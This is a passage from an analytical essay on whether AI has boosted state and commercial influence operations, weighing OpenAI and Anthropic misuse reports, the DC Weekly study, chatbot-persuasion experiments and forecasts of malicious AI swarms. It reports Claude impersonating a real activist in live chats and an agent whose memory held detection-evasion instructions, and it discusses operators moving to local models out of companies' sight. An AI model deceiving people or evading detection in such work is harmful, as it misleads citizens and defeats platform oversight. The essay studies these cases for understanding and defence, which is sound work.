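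Linvill said the operators would have "struggled a lot more" without AI, not that they could not have managed. They might have hired a fluent writer or editor instead, but their budget is unknown.

OpenAI may have the evidence to settle much of this. Operators who ask ChatGPT to polish an article have to supply a draft. If the company still has those drafts, editors could compare them with the published versions and judge which they would have accepted. Without that comparison, Linvill's reading is plausible, and it fits the Iranian case better than the claim that AI only saved the operators time.

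AI may well have helped the operators get articles past some editors, but there is little sign that many readers noticed them. Johnson reported that the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media. One outlet has 2 million Facebook followers, but that figure does not measure how many people read its Iranian articles.

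## The critics' case and the replies to it

Linvill had questioned Nimmo's findings by name two years before he commented on the Iranian case. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, responded to one of OpenAI's reports without mentioning Nimmo. Other researchers have studied propagandists' output, the persuasiveness of chatbots and autonomous AI agents for their own reasons, but some of their findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI merely makes operators faster.

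### What OpenAI can't see

Schneier made his objection in a few lines of *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, a June 2025 post on his blog, Schneier on Security. He called reports like OpenAI's "a brief window" into how malicious actors use AI. The models had not been good enough for such work a year earlier, he wrote, and in another year the operators would be running models on their own computers, where OpenAI could not observe them.

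The window opened earlier and stayed open longer than he said. OpenAI had already reported five operations in May 2024, and it was still finding new ones in October 2026. But the objection doesn't depend on the window closing completely. If careful operators are the first to switch to local models, those who keep using ChatGPT will tend to be the careless ones, and their failures are weak evidence about everyone else.

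The Chinese program of "cyber special operations" shows how much OpenAI could miss. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. She had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

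OpenAI concluded that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model. The user, an official, said that 300 operators worked on such operations in one province alone, and that teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI could not confirm which models they had used, and it would have found nothing if the official had been more careful.

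Still, the campaign did badly without ChatGPT too. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a site for sharing artwork, had 108. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so some posts may have done better before they disappeared. But the user also recorded one unit's results, and had every reason to make them look good. By that count, fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, or less than 0.3%, had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

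The case suggests the best reply to Schneier. An operation that runs a model locally hides its prompts, but its posts still have to appear where people can read them. Investigators can therefore judge whether the operation found an audience without seeing the prompts, although they may not be able to tell what AI contributed.

Anthropic provides a second sample, drawn from users of its model Claude. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company rated eight of them on Nimmo's scale.

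| Who ran the operation | Main distribution | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | A local radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | 4 |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Iranian messaging channels and other social media | 3 |
| Operator linked to the government of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Lone supporter of an opposition party in Bangladesh | Video channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 |
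| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and matching X accounts | 2 |
| Turkish technology company working in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | The group's own broadcasters and social media accounts | 2 |
| Lone operator in Kenya | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
| People working for Russian state media | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | No rating |

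Most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement, and the widest reach came through state media. The only operation in Category 4 used a radio station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had reportedly created in 2017, years before Claude was released. These findings agree with OpenAI's. But Anthropic said it had stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so early bans may explain some of the low ratings it gave, as they may for OpenAI's cases.

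Linvill questioned Nimmo's motives. "He works for a corporation," he said in an October 2024 profile carried by the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, and he thought this gave Nimmo "certain incentives to downplay the impact." In Nimmo's defense, his scale predates his job at OpenAI and relies on public evidence. But outsiders cannot check how the company chose which cases to publish.

According to the same profile, Nimmo was one of a handful of people investigating threats full-time at OpenAI, while Meta had a far larger team. In a recorded talk from OpenAI (2026), he said that AI agents now gave each investigator the equivalent of a couple of extra colleagues and had made detection "orders of magnitude better". The investigators give the agents rough characteristics to search for, so an operation that behaves in an unfamiliar way may still get past them. Nimmo rightly described his evidence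 as coming from "our little slice of the AI world". That evidence can show that AI often fails to bring an audience, but not how often it fails for operators whom no AI company has caught.

### When more output becomes a new ability

If an operation can produce enough material cheaply enough, critics can reasonably call that a new capability. The most detailed before-and-after evidence comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, 2025), a study of DC Weekly. This Russian-linked website posed as an American news outlet. Until September 20, 2023, it copied articles from other outlets, mostly The Gateway Pundit and RT, with minor changes. Then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. Its operators revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes along with the text.

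Wack and colleagues analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period beforehand. They compared against that period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have exaggerated the increase.

They also tested whether the switch had lowered the articles' quality. In a survey experiment, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both periods. A null result from 20 articles cannot rule out a small loss in persuasiveness.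 But professional partisan writers produced most of the older articles, so coming close to them is a strong result for the model.

The researchers' evidence that AI broadened the site's coverage is weaker. They used a statistical model to divide each article's content among 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article devoted to topic i. Entropy is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as it mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which Wack and colleagues interpret as greater diversity across the site. But the increase shows only that individual articles mixed more topics, since a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. Better evidence for their point is that the site began drawing on Fox News and Russian state media, whose articles the AI translated and gave the desired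 slant.

Both sides can cite this study. DC Weekly had been recycling other people's articles all along, and AI let it recycle more of them, which is efficiency in Nimmo's sense. But rewriting articles takes far more labor than copying them. The site averaged about 94 articles a day over the whole period, which would take about a dozen writers each rewriting eight a day. As with the A2Z network, whether AI gave the operator a new capability therefore depends on the operator's budget.

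The study did not measure the audience of the site, DC Weekly, but the site did help spread a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including some members of Congress, repeated the story on social media. The articles rewritten with AI probably made the site look like a real newspaper. That may have helped the yacht story, but nobody has shown that the story would have done worse on a site full of copied articles. Wack and colleagues also could not rule out that the site changed in other ways at the same time.

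Anthropic's cases from 2026 strengthen the argument about small operators. The French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, some of them telling the same story with opposite political slants. In Bangladesh, one person with 29 Claude accounts ran a program that generated 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts at a time. For the Iranian propaganda bodies, Claude drew up manuals and plans that, in Anthropic's judgment, would otherwise have required "a fully staffed program office". Anthropic did not measure the labor saved, but a small agency probably could not have afforded writers in that many languages.

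Nimmo himself supplied some evidence for this objection. In the June 2026 talk, he described a 2024 operation that used OpenAI's models to write replies for what looked like hundreds of accounts, giving the model a different personality each time. When OpenAI cut off access, the operation went offline for about ten weeks. If AI had only saved the operators work, they should have been able to continue more slowly without it. They may have needed the time only to connect their software to another model, but even so, they had apparently built an operation that people could not readily run by hand.

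The reply is that readers' attention does not grow with the supply of articles. "It's a hard and lonely life for a fake account on social media," Nimmo said in the talk, because it must compete with teenagers who spend their days trying to become influencers. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* gives one reason volume might still matter: people tend to believe claims they have heard repeatedly, and AI could make campaigns built on repetition more effective. But this works only if people see the claim repeatedly. The French agency's thousands of articles got little visible response, so the agency may have gained a capability but not reach.

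### Changing minds without a large audience

The Breakout Scale does not measure persuasion, so it could understate the effect of chatbots, which have turned out to be good at changing people's minds.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after, and the researchers compared their final opinions with a control group's. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of those conversations remained. Models persuaded best when told to give facts and evidence, although the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a percentage point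 to the effect.

A follow-up paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had time to prepare. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver in a few minutes.

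None of this contradicts Nimmo's claim about reach, because both studies recruited and paid their participants. An influence operation has to get strangers to start talking and keep them interested. The median conversation in the second study lasted 14 minutes. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues called people's willingness to hold such conversations outside a survey a "critical bottleneck." They added in their 2026 paper that "superlative persuasive capability does not imply limitless reach."

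The average effect on everyone an operation contacts is roughly the share who go through with the conversation multiplied by the average shift in their opinions. If 1% do, to pick a figure for illustration, an immediate shift of 12.9 points among them averages out to about 0.13 points across everyone contacted. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the shift had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later, which would average out to about 0.02 points.

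AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as the debaters, a much smaller gap than the 2,600-fold difference in views among the Fish Food tweets. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because a glance at a tweet has far less effect than a long conversation, but they suggest that most operators have more to gain from finding an audience than from arguing better.

One of Anthropic's cases shows how an operator can avoid having to find an audience. A network aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude read roughly 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knew, did not realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The activist had already won their trust, so the operators did not have to. AI made the impersonation easier to keep up,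 but the operators reached people through the activist's existing contacts. Anthropic had no evidence on whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

The objection is stronger for operations not aimed at a large audience. Much of the Chinese "cyber special operations" program aimed to wear down individual dissidents. The user described provoking Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted his account, and searches for his name brought up impostors instead. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction. The user also claimed that some dissidents had become less active or given up. A campaign like this can succeed even if only the victim reads its posts, so a low rating on the Breakout Scale is a poor measure of the harm. However, this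 case does not show that AI was responsible for the harm, since much of the harassment the user described required only willing people.

### Agents that might find their own audience

AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, might eventually distribute content as well as produce it.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how AI could give influence operations new capabilities. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents with persistent identities and memories that coordinate toward shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, need minimal human oversight and can work across platforms. They could map a social network, identify vulnerable communities and win followers in each with tailored messages. They could also test large numbers of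 messages and keep those that worked. If agents could do this reliably, operators would no longer need to buy an established account or fool an editor, and Nimmo's main argument would fail.

Schroeder and colleagues present the resulting harms as conditional. Their main historical example is the 2016 Russian trolling operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use it to illustrate the limits of human labor, which AI could remove. But if the trolls' problem was that their posts kept reaching the same small group, writing more of them would not have helped. AI agents would have to be better at getting into new communities while platforms tried to keep them out.

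By October 2026 this was still a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They expect combinations of people and AI to come first. People would supply credibility, local knowledge and access to platforms, which are much the same things that Nimmo thinks AI cannot supply.

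Operators have already automated parts of the work. In 2025 Anthropic reported on a commercial network that sold influence as a service, and by 2026 it had found larger and more sophisticated operations. The Turkish company, for instance, used Claude to build software for managing about 1,000 fake X accounts. The software made new accounts behave like ordinary ones for a while before using them, and a setting controlled how many artificial views each target received. One request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The software automates distribution of a sort, but it produces the appearance of an audience, and Anthropic found no sign that the operation had spread to real communities.

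The Iranian opposition network came closer to a swarm. Its members shared an AI agent whose memory files held approved sources, banned words and instructions for avoiding detection. The agent could keep producing content without someone directing every session, and it adapted to real people in live conversations. But a committee reviewed its work, and it had to use the activist's contacts because it had not made any of its own.
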